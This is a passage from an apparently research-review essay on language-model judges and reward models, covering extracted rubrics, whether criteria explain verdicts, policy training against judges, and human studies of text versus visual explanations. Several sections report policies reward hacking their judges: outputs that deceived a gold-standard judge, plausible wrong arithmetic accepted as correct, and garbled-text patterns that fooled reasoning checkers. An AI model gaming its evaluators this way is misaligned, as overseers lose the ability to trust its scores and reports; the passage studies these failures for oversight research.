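The description-length bound guarantees nothing for a list this long and so few comparisons, so the evidence for generalisation comes from these held-out tests. Xie and colleagues also repeated the extraction five times with different comparisons. Each run produced a different rubric, but the rubrics' scores on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points with Qwen3-8B. This suggests that average accuracy depends little on which comparisons are used, and that many lists fit the data about equally well but may still disagree on particular cases.

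### Rubrics written for each prompt

Several newer methods write a separate rubric for every prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues' *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a model contrast preferred and rejected answers to derive explicit rules and more general principles, then trains a rubric writer and a judge on them. Their reward model beat strong baselines of the same size by 8.4%, but by Xie and colleagues' count it needed 35,700 comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewards both the rubric writer and the judge when the final verdict matches the human label.

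Rubrics written for each prompt can fit the context better than one list for all prompts, and a model that writes them from the prompt alone still cannot tailor them to a particular answer. But what the system learned from the preferences is then in that model's weights, so reading the rubric for one prompt does not reveal what the next rubric will contain.

A rubric writer can also produce bad criteria. *C2* (2026) addresses this by training the judge with both helpful and misleading rubrics, made from 5,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. With Qwen3-8B, the judge averaged 78.5%, matching a judge that used rubrics from a model four times the size. A judge that learns to disregard bad rubrics should be more accurate, but its verdicts also depend less reliably on the rubric, which I think is a real drawback for oversight.

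### Can readers predict the verdicts?

No published study seems to have tested whether people who read such a list can predict the judge's verdicts on new pairs of answers.

Such a test would need a control group that makes predictions without the list, because people could often guess right just by picking the answer they like better. The informative pairs would be those where the list and ordinary taste conflict, as in the experiment with flipped labels.

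The closest studies use explanations of single answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and GPT-4.1 predicted how a model would answer related questions. In one condition, the explanation raised GPT-4.1's share of correct predictions from 44.5% to 58.6%, mostly because it guessed more often. Its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 73.3% to 76.8%. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which used GPT-5-mini as the predictor, found that more fluent rewrites of explanations were not necessarily more useful for prediction.

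How well lists transfer between judges gives some indirect evidence of whether a reader can predict a judge's choices from its list. If two judges apply the same list differently, the same prediction cannot be right for both. On the flipped labels, GPT-4o reached 66% agreement, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists, so the two must have disagreed on at least 16% of the cases. Anthropic's Claude models followed one of these lists better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, though not perfectly. Readers may thus be able to predict capable judges' choices from a list, but they cannot tell from the list alone how closely a particular judge will follow it.

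### How much of a verdict the criteria explain

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether judges' verdicts follow from their own scores on the criteria. They gave four language models a handwritten rubric with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each pair of answers, the judge scored every criterion and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the verdict $o$ from the five scores $f_j$:

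$$o = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_j + \epsilon$$

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. The table gives the share of the variance in verdicts that the better of the two versions left unexplained.

| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | – |
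| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

When DeepSeek-R1-32B judges without reasoning, all five scores together barely help to predict its verdict. This is strong evidence that the scores do not explain its decisions.

The unexplained share does not directly measure rationalisation. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) calls it implicit bias, but some of it may be random variation or formatting errors, since Feuer and colleagues recorded unreadable verdicts as "no preference". The prompt also told the judges to consider how much each criterion should matter for the given subject. A judge that followed this instruction by giving style more weight for a poem than for a proof would appear inconsistent in a regression with one fixed set of weights.

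A small unexplained share can also be misleading. If a judge picked the longer answer and then gave it higher marks on every criterion, the five scores would predict the verdict perfectly, but all of them would be rationalisations. Something like this may be happening, because the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93, so the scores for supposedly separate qualities such as style and correctness were almost interchangeable.

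*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by asking about each attribute in a separate query. It collected judgements from 21 language models on 50,013 pairs of answers and 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. For 19 of these judges, a weighted sum of the attribute judgements predicted about 82% of the judge's overall choices. These newer judges' overall choices seem to follow their attribute judgements more closely than those of the judges Feuer and colleagues tested, though the results are not directly comparable because *JudgeProfile* measured accuracy and Feuer and colleagues measured explained variance.

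Even clear scoring instructions do not fully control a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numerical scale of rubrics while keeping their meaning, then converted the scores back. To allow for random variation, it compared the resulting agreement with that between two runs on the original scale. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversal never improved agreement, and it affected every judge to some degree. Larger judges were not always less affected, since a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters had larger deficits in agreement than one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks.

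### What a list leaves out

A list of the right criteria may still not determine a verdict when the criteria conflict. Suppose a developer has ten comparisons and two candidate lists. List 1 is "prefer the more accurate answer; if they are equally accurate, prefer the more polite one". List 2 reverses the order.

| Comparisons | The two answers | People chose | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
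| 1–6 | Equally polite, one more accurate | The accurate one | Same | Same |
| 7–10 | Equally accurate, one more polite | The polite one | Same | Same |
| 11 | One accurate but curt, one polite but wrong | Unknown | The accurate one | The polite one |

Both lists reproduce all ten labels, but they disagree on the eleventh comparison, in which a user asks whether a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. List 1 selects the curt answer that warns the user, and List 2 selects the warm answer that calls the mushroom delicious, which could kill the user.

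The procedure from Inverse Constitutional AI would not settle this reliably. "Prefer accurate answers" gets a net score of 6 and "prefer polite answers" gets 4, so accuracy comes first in the list, but only because six of the comparisons happened to differ in accuracy. If six had differed in politeness instead, politeness would have come first. Because the criteria are readable, a developer can notice the missing priority and ask people to label a case like the eleventh.

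Real rubrics have the same gap. The rubric from Xie and colleagues calls for concise answers under one heading and comprehensive, detailed answers under another. Cao and colleagues found that judges resolve such conflicts differently. When 19 judges compared two home workout plans, all of them found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found plan A more insightful. But the 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which plan was better overall.

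One could therefore learn a weight for each criterion as well as its name. Cao and colleagues compared giving a judge a prompt that named six attributes with taking a weighted sum of its separate verdicts on each. The weighted sum was 1.8 to 2.8 points more accurate for three judges and made no real difference for the fourth. The weights are still readable and, unlike the prompt, specify how to handle conflicts between criteria.

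Fixed weights still miss preferences that depend on context. In Cao and colleagues' data, people or models preferred wordier answers in one dataset and shorter ones in another. Findeis and colleagues extracted a list that included conciseness from one group of annotators, and lists that often included more detail from another. Neither group's list worked well for the other group. A single list for everyone would have to average over these differences or state when each preference applies. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the training data was more accurate than the weighted sum for three of four judges. Cao and colleagues think this may be because the right weights vary between questions.

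Finally, two judges can interpret the same word differently. When judges in the same study chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Some of that disagreement probably comes from differences in knowledge rather than in how they interpret "accurate", but judges also vary in strictness. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that switching the judge model could change leniency in marking answers as accurate by up to 56.1 percentage points, while a more detailed prompt reduced it by 28.9 points.

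Judges can agree with each other and still apply a criterion differently from people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different kinds of judges often made the same mistakes when applying written criteria. It tentatively attributes this to conventions that the human raters followed but that were missing from the text. For example, raters might all have been trained not to deduct a point for a single spelling mistake, while a judge given only the words "correct spelling" would deduct one every time.

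## What happens when a policy is trained against a judge that reasons in words

The benchmarks above test judges on fixed sets of answers. Policy training is a harder test because it can make a rare phrasing common if the judge overrates it. A policy can exploit a judge that consistently overrates one phrase much more than a judge whose mistakes are scattered, so two judges that each get 5% of a test set wrong can train very different policies.

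*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward. A reward model's benchmark score only roughly predicts how well it will train a policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on its benchmark trained about equally good policies. When the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even top-scoring reward models often failed to help.

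### A large model as the gold standard

To detect overoptimisation, researchers need a second assessment of the policy's answers throughout training. People are too slow to provide this, so a large language model often does. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as their "gold-standard" judge. It scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. The team then trained smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these scored answers.

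The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold-standard score and $\hat{s}$ the judge's own. A judge that was 3 points off received 0.89. This second stage mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%.

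The reasoning and non-reasoning judges performed similarly on 738 held-out examples. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold-standard judge and 0 means chance, the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 85.9 and 89.3, and the non-reasoning judge with 14 billion scored 87.8. From these figures alone, a developer would have little reason to use reasoning, which took the 8-billion-parameter judge nearly 1,000 tokens per answer.

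Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their gold-standard scores peaked and then fell sharply. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, but none prevented the fall. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

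Policies trained with the two larger reasoning judges also scored close to 9 with the training judge, but their gold-standard scores kept rising. These scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, degraded as training went on, though less severely than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

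Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies' high scores came from outputs that deceived the gold-standard judge and other judges.

The high scores are therefore not evidence of better answers. They suggest that the reasoning judges generalised in a narrow sense, because these judges kept agreeing with the gold-standard judge even after the policy's answers had changed a great deal, including when the gold-standard judge was wrong. This may be more dangerous than the failure with non-reasoning judges, where the gap between their scores and the gold-standard scores at least revealed that something was wrong.

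### Whether the words or the computation did the work

Liu and colleagues also varied how the judges learned to reason and for how long. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold-standard judge on the fixed test and the gold-standard scores of the policies trained against it.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | High |
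| Long reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | High |
| Medium reasoning, 8B | 86.0 | Lower on average |
| Short reasoning, 8B | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium reasoning |
| Reasoning from reinforcement learning only, 8B | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| No reasoning but given rubrics, 14B | 89.7 | Reward hacking |

Three judges had agreement of about 86, but the policies trained against them had very different results. One judge had higher agreement than any other, yet the policies trained against it hacked it.

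The judges trained only by reinforcement learning wrote out reasoning but never saw the gold-standard judge's reasoning. The policies trained against them hacked them much as other policies hacked the non-reasoning judges, so writing out reasoning, even with the extra computation it involves, was not enough to prevent this hacking. Learning from the gold-standard judge's reasoning seems to have made the difference. That reasoning contains far more information than the score, which is a single digit from 0 to 9 and carries at most 3.3 bits. Some of the reasoning judges' advantage may therefore come from richer training data rather than from using language when they score an answer.

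For the rubric test, the gold-standard judge wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the answer. These criteria raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9, and of the trained one from 87.8 to 89.7, but did not stop the hacking. Having the right criteria in words was evidently not enough for a judge that had no intermediate steps to apply them. This fits the view that computation matters, but a judge may instead need words about the particular answer, which the criteria could not provide.

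The short, medium and long reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and the gold-standard judge scored policies higher when they were trained with longer reasoning. Extra computation could explain this, but longer reasoning also gave the judge more text to learn from. To separate these explanations, researchers could train policies against the vector judge from Yuan and colleagues, which learned from written assessments but does not write any when it judges. If those policies did as well as policies trained with a matched text judge, written reasoning would not be needed at scoring time.

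Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that the order of a judge's steps can matter more than whether it reasons in words. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about their answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

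When told to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, even though the proposed answer was still in view. A judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it makes errors itself, which is about 7% of the time here. The 71.9% rate is about ten times that. If the judge was recomputing as instructed, the proposed answer must have influenced its calculation, much as a verdict can shape a rationalisation. Committing first is promising for mathematics but hard to apply to essays or poems, which have no single answer to match.

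### When judges without reasons train better policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result from Liu and colleagues. The policies wrote short stories, and the gold-standard judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on pairs of Reddit stories labelled by votes. It gave verdicts without reasoning and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict its verdicts either directly or after reasoning.

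On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold-standard judge. The average lead for answer-only judges across all eight settings was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

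In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold-standard rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are not comparable, but the opposite trends are consistent with overoptimisation. More accurate versions of the same judge did not always train better policies. A version with 79.2% accuracy trained a stronger policy than a later one with 82.3%.

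The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning only, the recipe that also failed for Liu and colleagues. In both studies, the judges that trained the better-rated policies were also those that most resembled the gold-standard judge in whether they reasoned before answering. Part of each result could therefore come from habits those judges shared with the gold-standard judge rather than from better judgement. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare some of the stories, it preferred those from policies trained against answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories began with the same line when its gold-standard rating peaked, so a high rating did not require variety.

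Raychev and colleagues also fitted how the ratings change with size. For a policy with $P$ billion parameters and a judge with $R$ billion, the average rating of a run's five best checkpoints was approximately

$$\text{answer only: } a + 176\log_2 P + 136\log_2 R$$

$$\text{reasoning: } b + 119\log_2 P + 116\log_2 R$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Doubling the size of an answer-only judge thus went with a gain of about 136 points, and a judge larger than the policy could still help. The fit uses six coefficients for 16 configurations, each with a single run, so it describes these experiments rather than a general law. Larger policies also turned against reasoning judges sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run, at about step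 460.

Earlier work on reward models found a similar relation to size. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues showed that the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) notes that in that work policies overoptimised less against larger reward models, while a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

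Wang's own experiments asked whether the judge's skill or its lead over the policy determines how far a policy can fool it. Policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters trained on grade-school mathematics against eight judges, in 12 combinations. The judges saw the solution but not the correct answer, and replied "Yes" or "No" without reasoning. Wang measured how far each judge had been fooled as

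$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and $\text{FPR}_0$ is that share before training.

Judges that started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less. The rank correlation between $h$ late in training and the judge's initial AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation with the judge's lead over the policy was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. But with only 12 combinations, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. Larger judges were fooled less within each model family, but families differed widely at similar sizes. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, $h$ was 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

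### Do unfamiliar inputs become rare?

According to the density argument from 2018, a reward model trained on enough text will rarely be given an input it cannot score. Wang's false-positive rates are a fairly direct test of this for judges that read text, because they cover a judge's errors both before training and on what the policy later writes. The table gives the rates for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and three Qwen2.5 judges.

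| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| 3B | 27% | 86% |
| 7B | 16% | 47% |

Even the best judge became about three times as likely to accept a wrong answer. These rates should have stayed roughly constant if dense pretraining had made the policy's answers safe to score. Average accuracy on held-out problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations. With the same recipe but the true labels as reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward explains the smaller gain, at least for that policy.

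Most of the answers that fooled the judges looked ordinary. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these up to 31 instead of 41. This fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge, which had accepted some wrong answers from the beginning. To raise the judge's false-positive rate from 16% to 47%, the policy only needed to make the kinds of wrong answer the judge already accepted about 4.6 times as common relative to the kinds it rejected, without finding any unfamiliar text. So a policy could still exploit a judge's mistakes on familiar inputs even if unfamiliar ones became very rare.

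Judges from different model families share some of these mistakes. Zhou had judges from other families assess the policy's wrong answers before and after a round of training. A Llama judge accepted 48% of them before and 57% after, while a Gemma judge accepted 76% before and 92% after. Even when a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to agree, 55% of the wrong answers given after training were accepted. Wang found weaker transfer between judges, and errors that fooled the smallest Qwen judge almost never fooled a Llama judge.

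Unfamiliar text also remains a problem. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested models that check a mathematical answer against the correct one, which should be much easier than judging without it. Patterns such as empty characters and garbled text easily fooled all the checkers that wrote out their reasoning. Checkers that gave a direct verdict were notably more robust, and a policy trained against one of them showed no reward hacking.

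After fine-tuning, one reasoning checker recognised 62% of the correct answers that a rule-based program had missed, up from 49%. But the weakness remained, and training a policy with the fine-tuned checker led to reward hacking. The best policy averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% with the original checker and 55.0% with the rule-based program alone.

None of these studies tests a reward model that must pass everything through a language bottleneck, so such a design might still be harder for a policy to exploit. Wang's judges wrote no reasons. The reasoning judges from Liu and colleagues are closer to the 2018 proposal, but policies still produced outputs that both these judges and a much larger one scored wrongly.

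## Studies with people: are words easier to understand than pictures?

People overseeing the training could still catch a policy that fools its judge if they understand what the judge rewards. Leike and colleagues thought language might explain this better than visual techniques, especially for abstract concepts. Studies with people have measured which explanations they prefer, how well they can predict the model, and whether they distrust it when it is wrong. Doing well on one of these measures doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. In a study that directly compared text with pictures, most clinicians preferred text, but it made them worse at spotting wrong advice.

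### How the visual techniques work

Leike and colleagues cite *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) for visual techniques. The article is about combining several of them. The two most relevant here are feature visualisation and saliency maps.

Feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to, where a unit is a single neuron or a group of neurons that look for the same pattern across an image. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation. The result approximates

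$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[a(x) - \lambda\,\Omega(x)\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ is a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that discourages images that look like noise. For a unit that detects dogs, the result might be a picture full of dog faces.

A saliency map explains a network's response to a single input by highlighting the regions that affected the response. One method calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output. Another blurs one region at a time and records how much the output changes.

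Google's 2018 announcement of the article gives buttons, patches of cloth and buildings as examples of what neurons in the middle of an image network detect. These all have a typical appearance, but honesty does not, because whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker believes. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", and a saliency map highlights the year. The model might be rewarding correct dates, any specific number, or dates that match what the user already thinks. The map could look the same in all three cases, while an accurate sentence about what the model rewards could distinguish them.

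### What pictures revealed about learned rewards

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied saliency maps to reward models for simple games. In one game, an agent moves around a small grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The reward model was given pictures of the grid before and after each move, and the saliency map showed that it relied mostly on the "after" picture. This was surprising because the agent covers the block when it arrives, so the correct rule has to use the "before" picture, which shows where the block was.

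Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 otherwise. They tested this with handmade inputs. When there was no goal block, the model gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When there were two goal blocks and the agent had just reached one of them, it gave a reward close to 0.

The map helped here, but it only showed where the relevant pixels were. The researchers had to work out the rule themselves, and they expressed it in words. A map of how strongly each pixel matters can highlight a corner without showing whether the model rewards a block there or the absence of one.

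Knowing the rule was also not enough to predict the policy. A policy trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even after the researchers added a second goal block that changed the model's outputs. The fault would matter if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, since the agent would have an incentive to use it.

In the Atari game Seaquest, saliency maps showed that the reward model responded mostly to the score display. Its predictions became much noisier when the researchers removed the display, but a policy trained on them still scored 540, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency maps highlight major differences but also many irrelevant ones.

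*Understanding RL Vision* examined a related kind of network, a value function, which estimates the agent's chance of finishing a level in the platform game CoinRun. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. The researchers traced this to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that the network had mistaken for a coin.

They then checked their understanding by editing the network to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The agent went from failing 0.37% of levels because of buzzsaws to failing 12.76%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. This result is much stronger evidence than a convincing picture. But when buzzsaws were made invisible, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the researchers hadn't found.

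Feature visualisation failed almost completely on this network, producing only clouds of colour beyond the first layer. The researchers instead collected patches of real game frames that strongly activated each feature and labelled them by hand with words such as "coin" and "left end of platform".

Researchers often do not check their interpretations this carefully. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how people used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents and found that many of the explanations were subjective and impossible to falsify. It recommends treating the maps as exploratory tools, which is how Michaud and colleagues used them.

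### How well people predict a network from pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran two experiments, with 10 and 23 participants. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated part of an image network, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

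In the first experiment, participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations, so the visualisations helped. But with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same part of the network, they were right 92% of the time, and they were faster and more confident. In the second experiment, experts and lay people did not differ significantly.

The task was deliberately easy, because one of the two new photographs came from those with the highest activations and the other from those with the lowest. Participants could succeed by matching the overall look of the images without knowing which detail mattered. For example, if dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, participants could choose correctly without knowing which of the two the network detects.

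In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this harder kind of prediction with 323 crowdworkers and two experts. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Crowdworkers were right 60% of the time with no reference images, 67% with feature visualisations, and 66–67% with the alternatives, which included ordinary photographs. Reference images therefore improved crowdworkers' predictions of an intervention's effect by only about 7 percentage points.

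Developers of reward models also need to predict the effects of interventions. For example, to know whether a policy will pad its answers, they need to predict how the score changes when an answer gets longer but is otherwise the same.

### Why extreme examples can mislead

Feature visualisations can also be wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a small circuit that detects whether an input is a natural photograph or an image from the visualisation process, and sends the two kinds of input to different parts of the network. A unit with this circuit could respond to feathers in photographs but produce a doughnut or the Mona Lisa as its visualisation. After they manipulated every unit in the final layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

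Developers rarely tamper with their own networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified one. If a visualisation of "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate similar units to a photograph of a cat. But throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for visualisations were only about as similar to those for photographs of the same class as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were.

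There is also a mathematical reason to be cautious, because knowing where a function is highest and lowest reveals very little about it elsewhere. For example, between 0 and 1, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x^{10}$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.8$, $f$ is 0.8 and $g$ is about 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for general neural networks, someone who knows only the extremes cannot guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, or even guarantee to tell which of the two the function's value at a new input will be closer to.

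The proof is about images, but a description based only on a reward model's highest-scoring answers would have the same problem, because "rewards accuracy" and "rewards length" could fit those answers equally well.

### Do descriptions of neurons predict when they fire?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% with the best-scoring descriptions. They used a language model to generate sentences that fit each description, and to check whether the description fit other text that activated the neuron. They verified the test data by hand.

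When one of GPT-4's descriptions predicted that a neuron would fire, the neuron fired 64% of the time. When a neuron fired, its description covered the text only 50% of the time. Random descriptions did far worse, so GPT-4's descriptions contained some information about the neurons. But even simple descriptions were quite inaccurate. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" failed to respond to an instance of "Thursday" and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

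These descriptions had all scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on a test that compared activations predicted by GPT-4 with the real ones. That test used only ten passages per neuron, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" while its description reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The test would reveal the mistake only if one of the random passages contained "2001". If 1 passage in 10,000 contains it, the chance of that is about 0.05%. Among the 300 neurons, the original scores correlated at about −0.1 with the results of the new test.

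Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the described concepts. In one kind of test, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with certain neurons set to the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should become 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing them by how well their activations tracked the concept worked much better, so neurons with a causal effect existed, but the descriptions did not identify them.

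Some of the problem may come from describing single neurons, since networks often spread a concept over many. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by describing whole activation vectors. But Huang and colleagues also blame the vagueness of natural language. More than 30% of the descriptions in the full dataset used the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which may or may not include pasta. They would prefer a formal language, such as a programming language, which is easier to test but harder for most people to read. A formal language also seems unsuited to a concept like honesty, which has no formal definition.

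These figures do not show whether words are better or worse than pictures, because the tasks were too different. Borowski and colleagues asked people to choose between two extreme photographs, while Huang and colleagues had a language model check each description against individual passages.

### Text against saliency maps in the clinic

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text and pictures directly. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each assessed 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with the advice alone, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same image classifier gave the advice in every condition.

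Participants preferred text, giving it an average rank of 1.85 out of 4 (1 being best), compared with 2.05 for text and map together, 2.98 for no explanation and 3.11 for the map alone. Text also scored highest on all five qualities they rated. Participants thought the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

This preference did not lead to better decisions. Across all X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, participants given text explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those given maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both. Text made people more inclined to agree with the AI, which lowered their accuracy when the advice was wrong and raised it when the advice was right but the explanation was poor.

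The most harmful explanations contained mostly correct information. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but radiologists rated the accompanying explanations highly. When wrong advice came with a relatively accurate written explanation, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw the advice alone. These explanations resemble the Suez judge's praise for accuracy, which was true of the answer but had nothing to do with the verdict.

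The system first predicted a diagnosis, then wrote an explanation for it in a style learned from radiologists' reports, so the text could not have influenced the prediction. The study therefore shows that text written after a verdict can win the trust of trained readers. It doesn't show what would happen with text that accurately described the classifier's reasoning, because Kayser and colleagues had radiologists rate whether the explanations were clinically correct, not whether they were faithful.

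Text and maps together worked best when right advice had a good explanation or wrong advice had a poor one. In those cases, accuracy with both was 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with maps alone. A clinician could read the finding in the text and check whether the map highlighted the right part of the lung. A scalar reward model for text could offer something similar by highlighting the words that affected its score, though a policy might learn to write answers that make the highlights look sensible.

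Kayser and colleagues did not measure whether participants could predict the AI's diagnosis for a new X-ray, which they considered impractical in radiology. They cite earlier work by Hase and colleagues, who found that people's ratings of explanations did not correlate with how well they could predict a model's output. Surveying developers on which explanations they find clearest would therefore be a poor way to choose between text and pictures.

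### How much wrong explanations cost

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured how wrong explanations affect fact-checking. They divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups, and each person judged 20 claims written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation instead of the passages. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table shows the percentage of claims that each of these three groups judged correctly.

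| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59 | 61 | 49 |
| Claim and passages | 73 | 79 | 54 |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 74 | 87 | 35 |

On average, ChatGPT's explanations were as useful as passages and took about 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Some said the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages, while others said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

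How useful explanations are thus depends on how often the model is wrong. If $p$ is the share of verdicts that are right, the table implies that people will be right about

$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p)$$

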